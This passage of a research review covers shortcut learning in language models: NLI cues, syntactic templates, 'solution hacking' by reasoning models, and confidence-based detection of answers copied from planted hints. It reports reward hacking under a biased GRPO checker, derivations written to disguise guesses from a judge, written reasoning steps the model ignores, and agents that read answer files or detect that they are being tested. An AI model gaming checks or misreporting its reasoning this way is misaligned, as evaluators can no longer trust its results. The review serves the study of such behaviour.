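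The position results are weaker evidence of shortcuts. "Red is red" is not correlated with any label, so a model has no rule to learn from it. In one case, a model treated a premise as a series of repetitions and missed the relevant sentence at the end. This is a failure to ignore irrelevant text, which Yuan and colleagues classify as distraction.

A model that gives the same answer to every question can also appear to use a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues describe ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, as the most affected by shortcuts. With three examples in the prompt, it got 100% of the HANS entailments right and 0% of the rest. But it scored only 35.6% on the standard set, where answering "entailment" every time would score 33.3%, so it was probably ignoring the sentences.

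### Larger models and step-by-step prompts

Yuan and colleagues report that the larger Llama 2 models relied more on shortcuts, both with and without examples in the prompt. The models' accuracies on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer support this claim in only one of these two settings.

| Prompt and rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, shared words | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
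| No examples, unbroken stretch | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| No examples, complete clause | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Three examples, shared words | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Three examples, unbroken stretch | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Three examples, complete clause | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Without examples, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest on all three rules. With examples, accuracy fell steeply as size increased, and the largest model answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. It scored 57.8% on the standard set, so it was not giving that answer to everything.

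This resembles the lazy-learner result, except that nobody planted a cue. The three examples were drawn at random from MNLI, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that models picked up biases from them. If all three labels were equally likely at each draw, the chance of getting one example of each would be 6/27, or 22%, so most prompts would leave out at least one label. That could easily skew the answers.

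Step-by-step prompting did best of the remedies in the study, but it made Llama 2 13B no better at telling clause pairs that are entailments from those that are not. The model just answered "entailment" less often. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on pairs that are not entailments and fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on pairs that are. The average of the two went from 48.4% to 47.8%, about what guessing would give.

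GPT-4's average rose from 88.4% to 95.0% on clause pairs but fell from 84.7% to 79.7% on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. On the negation test, seven of the eight models improved with step-by-step reasoning, but most of them also improved on the standard set. The gap between the two sets narrowed for five models, most for Gemini-Pro (from 23.1 points to 7.5), and widened for three.

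Models can also follow the shortcut in their written reasoning. Gemini-Pro was given the sentence "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked whether it implied that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea and wrongly concluded that it followed.

Besides accuracy, the suite has four metrics. One is the model's stated confidence, which rarely fell below 60% and was often far above its accuracy. Another uses BERT embeddings to measure how similar the model's output is to the prompt. A third checks the explanation for contradictions between steps, and the fourth averages the similarity and contradiction scores. Most models scored below 50% on the contradiction check, meaning that the checker found contradictions in over half of their explanations. The checker was an NLI classifier, and it failed an explanation if it gave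 any pair of steps more than a one-in-three chance of being contradictory. NLI classifiers often treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, so the low scores may partly reflect the checker's own errors.

### Inference without nouns

A more recent experiment removes information instead of adding it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from inference pairs and measured how much of a model's performance remained. Without its nouns, the earlier premise about the woman selling bamboo sticks reads something like "A selling talking to two on a loading". The hypothesis that she is not charging for the sticks becomes "The is not charging for the". A person can't tell what either sentence is about, but the word "not" is still there, and in MNLI it suggests a contradiction.

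Earlier work had found that fine-tuned models keep much of their accuracy on such fragments. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test with fine-tuned models and eight prompted language models. They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds by writers who had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. This requirement makes ANLI less likely to contain the writing habits that give away the answer in MNLI.

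Models differ in how well they do on the full text, so the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on the full text, s_pert is the score after the deletion, and c is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on the full pairs and 72.8% without nouns. Its margin over chance fell from 54.5 points to 39.5, so R is 72. A model that fell to chance would have an R of 0.

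| Model | MNLI, full text | MNLI, share kept | ANLI, full text | ANLI, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
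| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model that answers without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its performance on MNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo 3 models, which were trained on the same data, kept almost the same share of their MNLI performance, although one has over four times as many weights as the other. Shuffling the words produced a similar contrast between the datasets.

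Raw accuracy would have been misleading for some of these models, because deleting words pushes them towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs and, measured by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its performance. To correct for this, the researchers took the model's score for each label, subtracted that label's average score over all pairs, and picked the highest result. This prevents a label such as "neutral" from being chosen just because the model gives it a high score on every pair. The corrected figure for DeepSeek is 49%. The scores needed for the correction were not available for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures may be too low.

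Solved examples in the prompt did little to help the models with the fragments. OLMo 3 32B kept 72% of its MNLI performance whether or not the five examples in its prompt had nouns. By contrast, fine-tuning RoBERTa on pairs without nouns recovered part of the loss, raising its accuracy on such pairs from 72.8% to 77.7%.

### Had the models seen the answers before?

MNLI has been on the web for years, so a model might label a fragment correctly because it remembers the original pair. If so, the result would say nothing about shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways:

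1. They hid a word and had Qwen3.8 fill it in. At first it was right 43–70% of the time on tasks with two sentences, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. With words that appeared nowhere else in the pair, it recovered 29% in MNLI and 27–34% in the three rounds of ANLI.
2. They checked how probable the models found the least predictable parts of each text, since a text seen in training should contain few surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI stood out as familiar and MNLI did not.
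3. They searched OLMo's public pretraining data for exact runs of 13 words. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from the first two ANLI rounds but only 21% of those from MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset were there in 4% of cases at most.

The figures for ANLI are probably high because the premises of those two rounds come from Wikipedia. Models were much less robust on ANLI than on the other dataset, though they should have been more robust on it if familiar text protected them against deletions.

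The researchers also compared pairs with a familiar premise to other pairs within each dataset. They made 80 comparisons across four models, four datasets and five kinds of deletion or shuffling. Only seven showed a reliable difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. This is good evidence against a large effect of memorisation in the open models. It is less conclusive for the other models, whose training data is secret. A search for exact matches would also miss copies in a different format.

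To test for shortcuts, they followed Gururangan and colleagues in using a hypothesis-only classifier to split the MNLI pairs into easy ones, which it got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. With the nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, and Qwen3.8 lost 2.0 points less. With only nouns and verbs left, the three models that had been most robust on MNLI lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. That deletion removes function words, including "not" and "no", which carry many of MNLI's cues.

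But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on the easy pairs without nouns, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no difference. So on MNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts comes from the open models.

### New pairs that no model had seen

The most convincing part of the study uses 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of these premises, two other language models wrote hypotheses under two sets of instructions. One set followed MNLI's instructions and included MNLI pairs as examples. The other ruled out well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers kept only the pairs to which volunteers gave the intended label, which left 168 in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid those cues. The remaining 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

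The two styles differed as instructed. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the first style and 41.9% on the second, and negative words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions but in none of the other contradictions. The table shows the share of above-chance performance that each model kept.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
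|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

With the nouns removed, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style pairs, which none of them could have memorised. Among these pairs, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. The difference was statistically reliable for seven models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Grok, which had shown no such difference on MNLI.

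When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested did better on the cue-free pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat this reversal as further evidence for shortcuts, since the deletion removes the cues. However, a model that understood every sentence would also lose accuracy. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction, and deleting it from "the bridge did not open" reverses the meaning. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so more of their content may have survived. The results without nouns are better evidence, because deleting nouns leaves the cue in place but removes information the model would need to understand the pair.

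The cues do not explain the whole difference between MNLI and ANLI. Models that answer directly kept 37–57% of their performance on the cue-free pairs but at most 29% on ANLI. ANLI seems to depend more on specific facts. With numbers deleted, the open models kept at least 96% of their performance on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI.

Most of the new pairs had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The differences for DeepSeek (53% versus 49%) and Grok (50% versus 42%) are also small for sets of this size. The result is persuasive because it is consistent across eight models.

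### The reasoning model

Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, and the researchers could not switch this off. It was the only model that kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI (38% against 43%). Reasoning might lead a model to use any facts left in the fragments instead of relying on the wording of the hypothesis.

It is too early to conclude that reasoning removes the shortcut. The figures come from only the first 400 pairs of each task, so the MNLI figure has a standard error of about six percentage points. Mistral Large 3, which does not reason and also lacks the correction for answer bias, is fairly close, at 36% and 23%. Grok, like the other models, also did better with MNLI-style hypotheses on the new pairs.

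### Can use a cue, or does use it?

Every model scored between 93% and 98% on the full text of the cue-free pairs, so the models could make the inference without a cue. The test with the nouns removed shows that they can also use the wording of the hypothesis when they have little else to go on, which is a sensible way to guess. It does not show whether they rely on the wording when they have the full text. Measuring that would require keeping the nouns and changing only the cue, as the negation test in the Shortcut Suite does.

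Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's main conclusion about benchmarks is therefore that a high MNLI score can come from inference, cues or a mixture, and that the source cannot be determined from the score alone. They also tested models on BioASQ, which has yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. When they removed all the evidence, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. These percentages are based on how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A classifier that saw only the BioASQ questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording was not the source of the models' remaining performance, which probably came from their knowledge of biology.

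### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Grammar can also be a cue. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If most training questions with that pattern are about countries, a model could learn to respond to the pattern with a country. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a sequence of parts of speech a *syntactic template*. In one of their examples, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

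To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the facts in the pattern the model had learned for them and in the pattern of a different subject. They also tested versions that used different words in the same pattern and paraphrases that changed the pattern. These are the shares of correct answers for the smallest and largest models.

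| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other subject's pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by about half when a fact appeared in a sentence pattern associated with another subject, and the larger model was no more robust. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. But accuracy was low everywhere with random words, so giving the expected answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was not typical of these models.

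The fall is not clearly a failure. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, such as "a fundamental association with", so that the words would not reveal the subject. This left the sentence pattern as one of the few signs of which fact was intended. Paris, for example, has a fundamental association with both France and the Seine. A model that used the pattern to choose between possible answers was using the best information in its training data, much like a model that learns "honestly" in the Shortcut Maze.

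The tests on models without this special training avoid the difficulty because their prompts describe ordinary tasks. The researchers took prompt templates from FlanV2 and compared those that seemed to belong to a task with those from elsewhere. On tweets labelled for sentiment, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in a familiar pattern and 0.48 with synonyms in an unfamiliar one. On inference pairs from SNLI, its score dropped from 0.61 to 0.46.

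For Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, the same comparison on SNLI gave 0.84 and 0.81, which is hardly a drop. Its results for tweets are erratic, with 0.33 for synonyms in both patterns but 0.67 and 0.22 for antonyms. All its tweet scores are close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they come from very few test items. Shaib and colleagues also report the effect in GPT-4o. They found that links between sentence patterns and subjects can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

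### Which older findings still hold?

Most of the models in these studies are now out of date, and findings about language models become outdated quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested each of 50 widely cited findings on all 20 models in a set released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to show how the effect changed with release date and estimated its size at the end of September 2026, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means an effect as strong as in the original paper. They call a finding "expired" if this estimate is 0.2 or less.

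By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger. An expired finding can still hold for individual models, since the standard is based on the trend.

Several of the findings concern cues in a broad sense, mostly in models that judge or comment on other people's work.

| Finding | Possible cue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judges prefer longer answers | Length | Weakened |
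| Models prefer abstracts written by AI | Style | Expired, with a trend towards the reverse |
| Judges prefer their own answers | Style or authorship | Strengthened |
| Praise follows the user's preference | What the user seems to want | Strengthened |

Length is the clearest example of a surface cue, because making an answer longer does not in itself make it better. The others are more ambiguous. A model might prefer its own answer because it recognises the style, but also because the answer reflects the same beliefs it uses to judge.

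The findings that no longer hold are mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. The low accuracies in the Shortcut Suite probably belong in this group. In 2024 GPT-4 got 85.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, but only 54.3% with a stray negation such as "and green is not red". The models of 2026 handle new, clearly labelled pairs almost without error, so a stray negation would probably not lower the best models' accuracy by 31 points, though this needs a test.

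The claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts also has little recent support. The evidence for it comes from models released no later than 2024 (GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The two newer OLMo 3 models kept very similar shares of their MNLI performance when tested without nouns. But the prompts in that experiment contained no planted cues, so it does not directly contradict the lazy-learner result.

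The use of MNLI's wording is the shortcut most likely to be current, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found it in models from 2026. The evidence on sentence patterns is older. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the retest, Turner (2026) warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that researchers were still using in papers published two years later. GPT-4o is also the closed model in which Shaib and colleagues found their effect, and its successors may well behave differently.

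## Shortcuts in reasoning and agent tasks

A classifier outputs only a label. A reasoning model writes out a derivation before it answers, and an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a file system or a code runner, takes a series of actions. People who set reasoning and agent tasks usually care about how the model reaches its result as well as the result itself. For example, they give a model a physics problem to find out whether it can derive the answer, and a lucky guess is little evidence that it can.

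Reasoning and agent tasks widen the range of possible cues. A model may be able to take a shortcut if the answer is easy to guess and check, if the prompt leaks it, or if the agent can reach a tool its instructions forbid, even when no word in the problem is associated with the right answer. If the prompt leaks the answer, researchers can remove the leak and see whether the model still succeeds, much as Pfungst did with Hans. If the answer is guessable, there is no leak to remove, so someone has to read the model's derivation.

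### Right answers without a derivation

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026) measures how often reasoning models guess. It defines *solution hacking* as reaching the right answer while replacing an essential step of the derivation with search, guessing, recall or bare assertion. Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on its role in the solution. For example, trying candidate answers is legitimate if experts accept that method for the problem and the candidates cover every possibility, but it is a hack if the model stops at the first candidate that fits without ruling out the others.

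In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt in which the metal makes up 81% of the mass. It tried thallium sulphate, confirmed that the figure was 81%, and stopped without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In another, the task was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope, which a solver should derive from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

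A panel of language models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard specialist questions. It also judged 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of the textbook solutions, 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the Humanity's Last Exam solutions. These percentages include wrong solutions, although the definition applies only to right answers.

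Hacks inflate a model's score. If A is the model's accuracy and h is the share of its right answers that are hacks, its accuracy without the hacks is A(1 − h). The table gives these figures for six of the models on the harder problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
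| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but drops to third place without the flagged answers. Weaker models generally hacked more, and newer versions usually hacked less than older ones, though Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. On the same set of problems, the share of flagged answers fell from 50.3% for Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

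Factors other than difficulty also affect how often the panel flags solutions. It flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. One possible reason is that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula.

### How reliable was the judge?

A panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 voted on whether solutions were hacked. The models did not see the reference answer, and none voted on its own solutions. To calibrate the panel, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions as hacked or clean, with one specialist per solution, and found hacks in 35.2% of them.

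The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of the solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%. In chemistry, the panel's 64.9% was slightly below the 67% that such a judge would have scored. The panel missed more than half of the chemistry hacks. Catching one can require a judge to do the chemistry that the model skipped, as with the thallium hack.

Overall, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* treats its percentages as lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks in the specialists' sample and raised only 32 false alarms. That reasoning may not hold for a model that seldom hacks, because more of its solutions are clean and could be wrongly flagged. A separate correction, based on the error rates of an earlier judge, raised the estimates for three leading models in all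 three subjects.

An ordinary check for mistakes cannot reliably identify shortcuts, because a numerical search can be correct at every step and still avoid the analysis that the problem was meant to test. When the researchers tried a checker that looked only for faulty steps, it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones for minor errors.

### What happened when prompts ruled shortcuts out

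The researchers then wrote four prompts that discouraged hacking and let the model answer that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The "guardrail" prompt explained the grading rule but allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method. The strictest, "pre-commit", required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The researchers tested each prompt on the panel's three models, using competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam.

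| Prompt | Accuracy | Right and not flagged | Solutions flagged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

The pre-commit prompt lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, 3.4 of which came from losing clean right answers. It mostly removed hacked answers, but also made the models give up on some problems they could solve. The guardrail prompt nearly halved the flagged share without reducing the number of clean right answers.

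*Right Answer, Wrong Method* argues that if the models could have derived the answers they hacked, they would have done so under these prompts, and the share of clean right answers would have risen. On competition mathematics, that share rose with one prompt, from 51.9% to 56.2%. On the hardest problems it stayed flat, which suggests that the models hacked because they could not derive the answers.

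However, the fall in flagged solutions may exaggerate the change in behaviour. The prompts described what the judge checked for, so a model could make a guess look more like a derivation. The judge was already missing many hacks before the models had this information.

### Hints and biased rewards

Planted cues make the diagnosis easier because researchers can remove them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, testing three small models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, on hard mathematics questions and questions about what a piece of code does. In mathematics, the three settings were as follows.

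| Setting | Planted cue | Where the model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | A sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 42 | In the prompt, with no special training |
| Implicit hint | The question's number is the same as its answer | In training and in the test prompt |
| Biased reward | The checker accepts the right answer or any multiple of 5 | In training only |

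With either kind of hint, a solution counts as a shortcut if the model gets the answer right with the hint and wrong without it. With the biased reward, a solution counts as a shortcut if its answer passes the biased checker but fails an unbiased one.

The last two settings use a common reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several solutions to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

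Suppose that question 42 has the answer 42. At first the question number doesn't affect the model's answer. But if the number ever leads the model to answer 42, that solution scores even if its algebra is wrong. Copying the number succeeds on all of the hard questions and algebra on only some, so repeated training can favour copying without anyone pointing out the pattern. The biased checker works in a similar way, since an answer of 10 scores on any question.

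Zhang and colleagues continued training until the model earned more reward than a copy trained without the loophole. The model that had learned to use the implicit hint failed when they removed the hint or made it misleading. This is an extreme case, like the Shortcut Maze at λ = 1, because the question's number was right every time.

### Confidence that comes too early

A model that has copied an answer may still write a plausible derivation for it. When GPT-4o tried to detect shortcuts in mathematics by reading Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning, its F1 score was between 0.60 and 0.64. If half the solutions were shortcuts, flagging every solution would score 0.67.

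Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at how sure the model was of its answer at each stage. They cut off the reasoning after every step, inserted markers that made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pᵢ of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They then calculated

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more tokens. The area under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning gives the solution a single score. A model that derives its answer tends to become confident gradually. One that copies the answer is often confident from the beginning, so its score is higher.

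The table shows how well this worked for Qwen2.5-3B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut solution scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The alternative method, resampling, draws eight answers at each stage.

| Setting | Maths, early confidence | Maths, resampling | Code, early confidence | Code, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
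| Explicit hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| Implicit hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.708 |
| Biased reward | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

Neither method was clearly better in mathematics, but the confidence method was 11 to 18 times faster across the three models. It did worse on code, where answers are longer and the first token is less informative about the rest. Asking the model directly how confident it was worked badly. In most settings, the model reported less confidence when it was using a shortcut.

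A model can be confident early because a question is easy, so early confidence does not prove that it took a shortcut. The researchers kept only hard mathematics questions, which makes this less of a problem in their data than it would be in ordinary use. They also used examples to set the threshold for flagging a solution, and they already knew which of these took a shortcut. A developer who does not know the loophole would have no such examples.

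### Two-step questions

A factual question can have a shortcut even when the prompt contains no hint. One example is "Which country did the composer of *Finlandia* come from?" A model is meant to identify the composer, Jean Sibelius, and then recall that he came from Finland. But it could infer the country from the title without identifying him. For *Carmen*, the same shortcut would give Spain because the opera is set in Seville, but its composer, Georges Bizet, was French.

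*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments on models that answer such questions without writing down any steps. One group of researchers translated a model's internal activity into words. When the model took both steps, the missing link (here, the composer) appeared there. When the first and last items were directly associated, the link often did not form. On questions without those associations, accuracy fell by a factor of nearly three.

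The size of this drop is not an exact measure of how many answers came from shortcuts, because questions without a direct association may also concern less familiar facts. But other evidence in the survey also suggests that models use shortcuts. If researchers edit a model so that it attributes *Carmen* to Sibelius, its answer about the composer's country should change to Finland. Pan and colleagues report that such edits often fail to carry over to two-step questions because the model has stored a direct link between the first and last items.

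In arithmetic problems, some models took a different shortcut and ignored order, as if 7 − 3 were the same as 3 − 7. This worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements. In another study in the survey, models guessed plausible answers when a question contained distracting facts. Fine-tuning taught them to look up the intermediate facts in sequence, so this tendency is not a fixed limit on what they can learn.

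### When the written step is only decoration

Asking a model to write down the intermediate step might help, because if it writes "Bizet" first, it can get from Bizet to France. But it might also write the step and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this possibility in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* by training tiny language models from scratch on chains of arithmetic.

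In their main experiment, a chain has the form a × b − c → d − c → o. The model should multiply a and b to get d, then subtract c to get the answer o. All results are remainders after division by 97. The researchers put random errors into 10% of the written steps and only 1% of the problems, but left the final answers correct.

Early in training, the model calculated the answer from the written step and was right about 90% of the time. Later it worked directly from the original problem and was right about 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced the written number d at that stage, the answer usually stayed the same. Ignoring the step was more accurate because the step contained more errors than the problem did, but it took more work because the model had to do two operations at once.

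The researchers then looked at what happens when some factors are easy to multiply by. They used chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, taking remainders after division by 38, and counted c values of 0, 2 and 19 as shortcuts. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. If c is 19, the model needs to know only whether d is even, because the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when it is odd.

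When c = 2, the answer must be even, but it is rarely 0. Twice a number leaves a remainder of 0 only if the number is 0 or 19, which happens about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that the answer is probably 0 in all three cases, which is wrong for c = 2.

With these easy factors, the model more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step, and its answers depended less on the step. The researchers conclude that the easy factors encouraged the model to skip the step. However, some of this difference would appear even in a model that never skips. If c is 0, replacing d does not change the correct answer. When d is replaced at random, a model that always uses the written step would keep its answer in about 52% of the easy cases (if the three factors are equally common) and about 8% of all cases.

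The main experiment does not have this flaw, because changing d in d − c always changes the result, so it is the better evidence that a model can write down a step without using it. The evidence about easy factors is compatible with skipping but does not establish how much skipping occurred.

### Literal mazes

With actual mazes, a model can reach the answer by an unexpected method without using any cue. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 110 pictures of mazes, with grids ranging from 5×5 to 20×20. The model had to say whether a path existed and, if so, list the moves of a shortest one. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 ordinary mazes with a medium amount of reasoning and 15 with none.

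The models seemed to solve the mazes in two stages. First they turned the picture into a text grid, marking row by row which squares were walls. Then they tried paths in words, going back whenever they hit a wall. "BFS" in the title stands for breadth-first search, which explores all squares one move away, then all squares two moves away, and so on. The quoted reasoning looks more like trial and error.

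That reasoning comes from Claude models, whose working was visible. For GPT-5.5, the strategy is an inference from the fact that it solved more mazes with more reasoning. Two further tests clarify what was going on:

- **Giving the model the grid.** When Claude Opus 4.7 received a correct text grid instead of a picture, it solved 90 of 100 mazes, up from 31. Its main difficulty had been reading the picture.
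- **Forbidding the grid.** A different prompt told models to trace the path by eye and not to write out a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one.

The usual prompt may have encouraged the strategy, because it asked for the size of the grid and a list of moves up, down, left and right. A person would also have to do some counting to answer in that form. Rodríguez Salgado says that people trace even the largest mazes in seconds, but did not time anyone.

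GPT-5.5 solved four of ten extra-hard 20×20 mazes. It reached its output limit on only two of the six it failed, although Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to that limit. On three others, it gave the right path length, but its path did not match the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of these answers may have been correct.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, presented mazes only as text, either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters with "#" for a wall. When told to reason step by step on mazes up to 7×7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, solved 80–86% with the lists and 16–34% with the grids. The model can read the connections directly from a list but has to work them out from a grid. Its ability to solve the mazes therefore depended heavily on the format, but the results do not show that it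 was exploiting a cue.

### Is a slower but valid method a shortcut?

Searching a maze square by square is slow, and it is not what a test of visual planning is meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a strategy that works on the standard test but fails under harder conditions. Square-by-square search does not fit this definition because it relies on the walls, which are the core feature of a maze, and not on a correlation that could fail to hold in other mazes. It would work on any maze if the model read the picture correctly and had enough room to finish.

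A score of 96% is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can find paths through mazes of this size, but poor evidence that it does so by looking. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who needs a route can accept any method that reliably produces one, though they may object to the cost, while a researcher who studies visual perception needs the model to solve the maze by looking.

By this distinction, one of the main examples in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is valid, although the paper classes it as a hack. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root of that number, which is about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until six of them gave the right product. Every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct and the only one possible, despite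 the paper's objection that the model only checked a candidate.

In the thallium case, by contrast, the 81% figure fits thallium sulphate, but the model did nothing to rule out other salts. On another problem, the same habit could lead it to accept the first compound that matched even though a second one also matched. This is much closer to a shortcut in the original sense. A count that includes both kinds of case measures how often models depart from the expected method, not how often their reasoning is unsound.

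### Agents with a chance to cheat

An agent can take shortcuts in its actions as well as its reasoning, for instance by reading a file that contains the answers. This behavior overlaps with reward hacking. It also complicates testing for shortcuts, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

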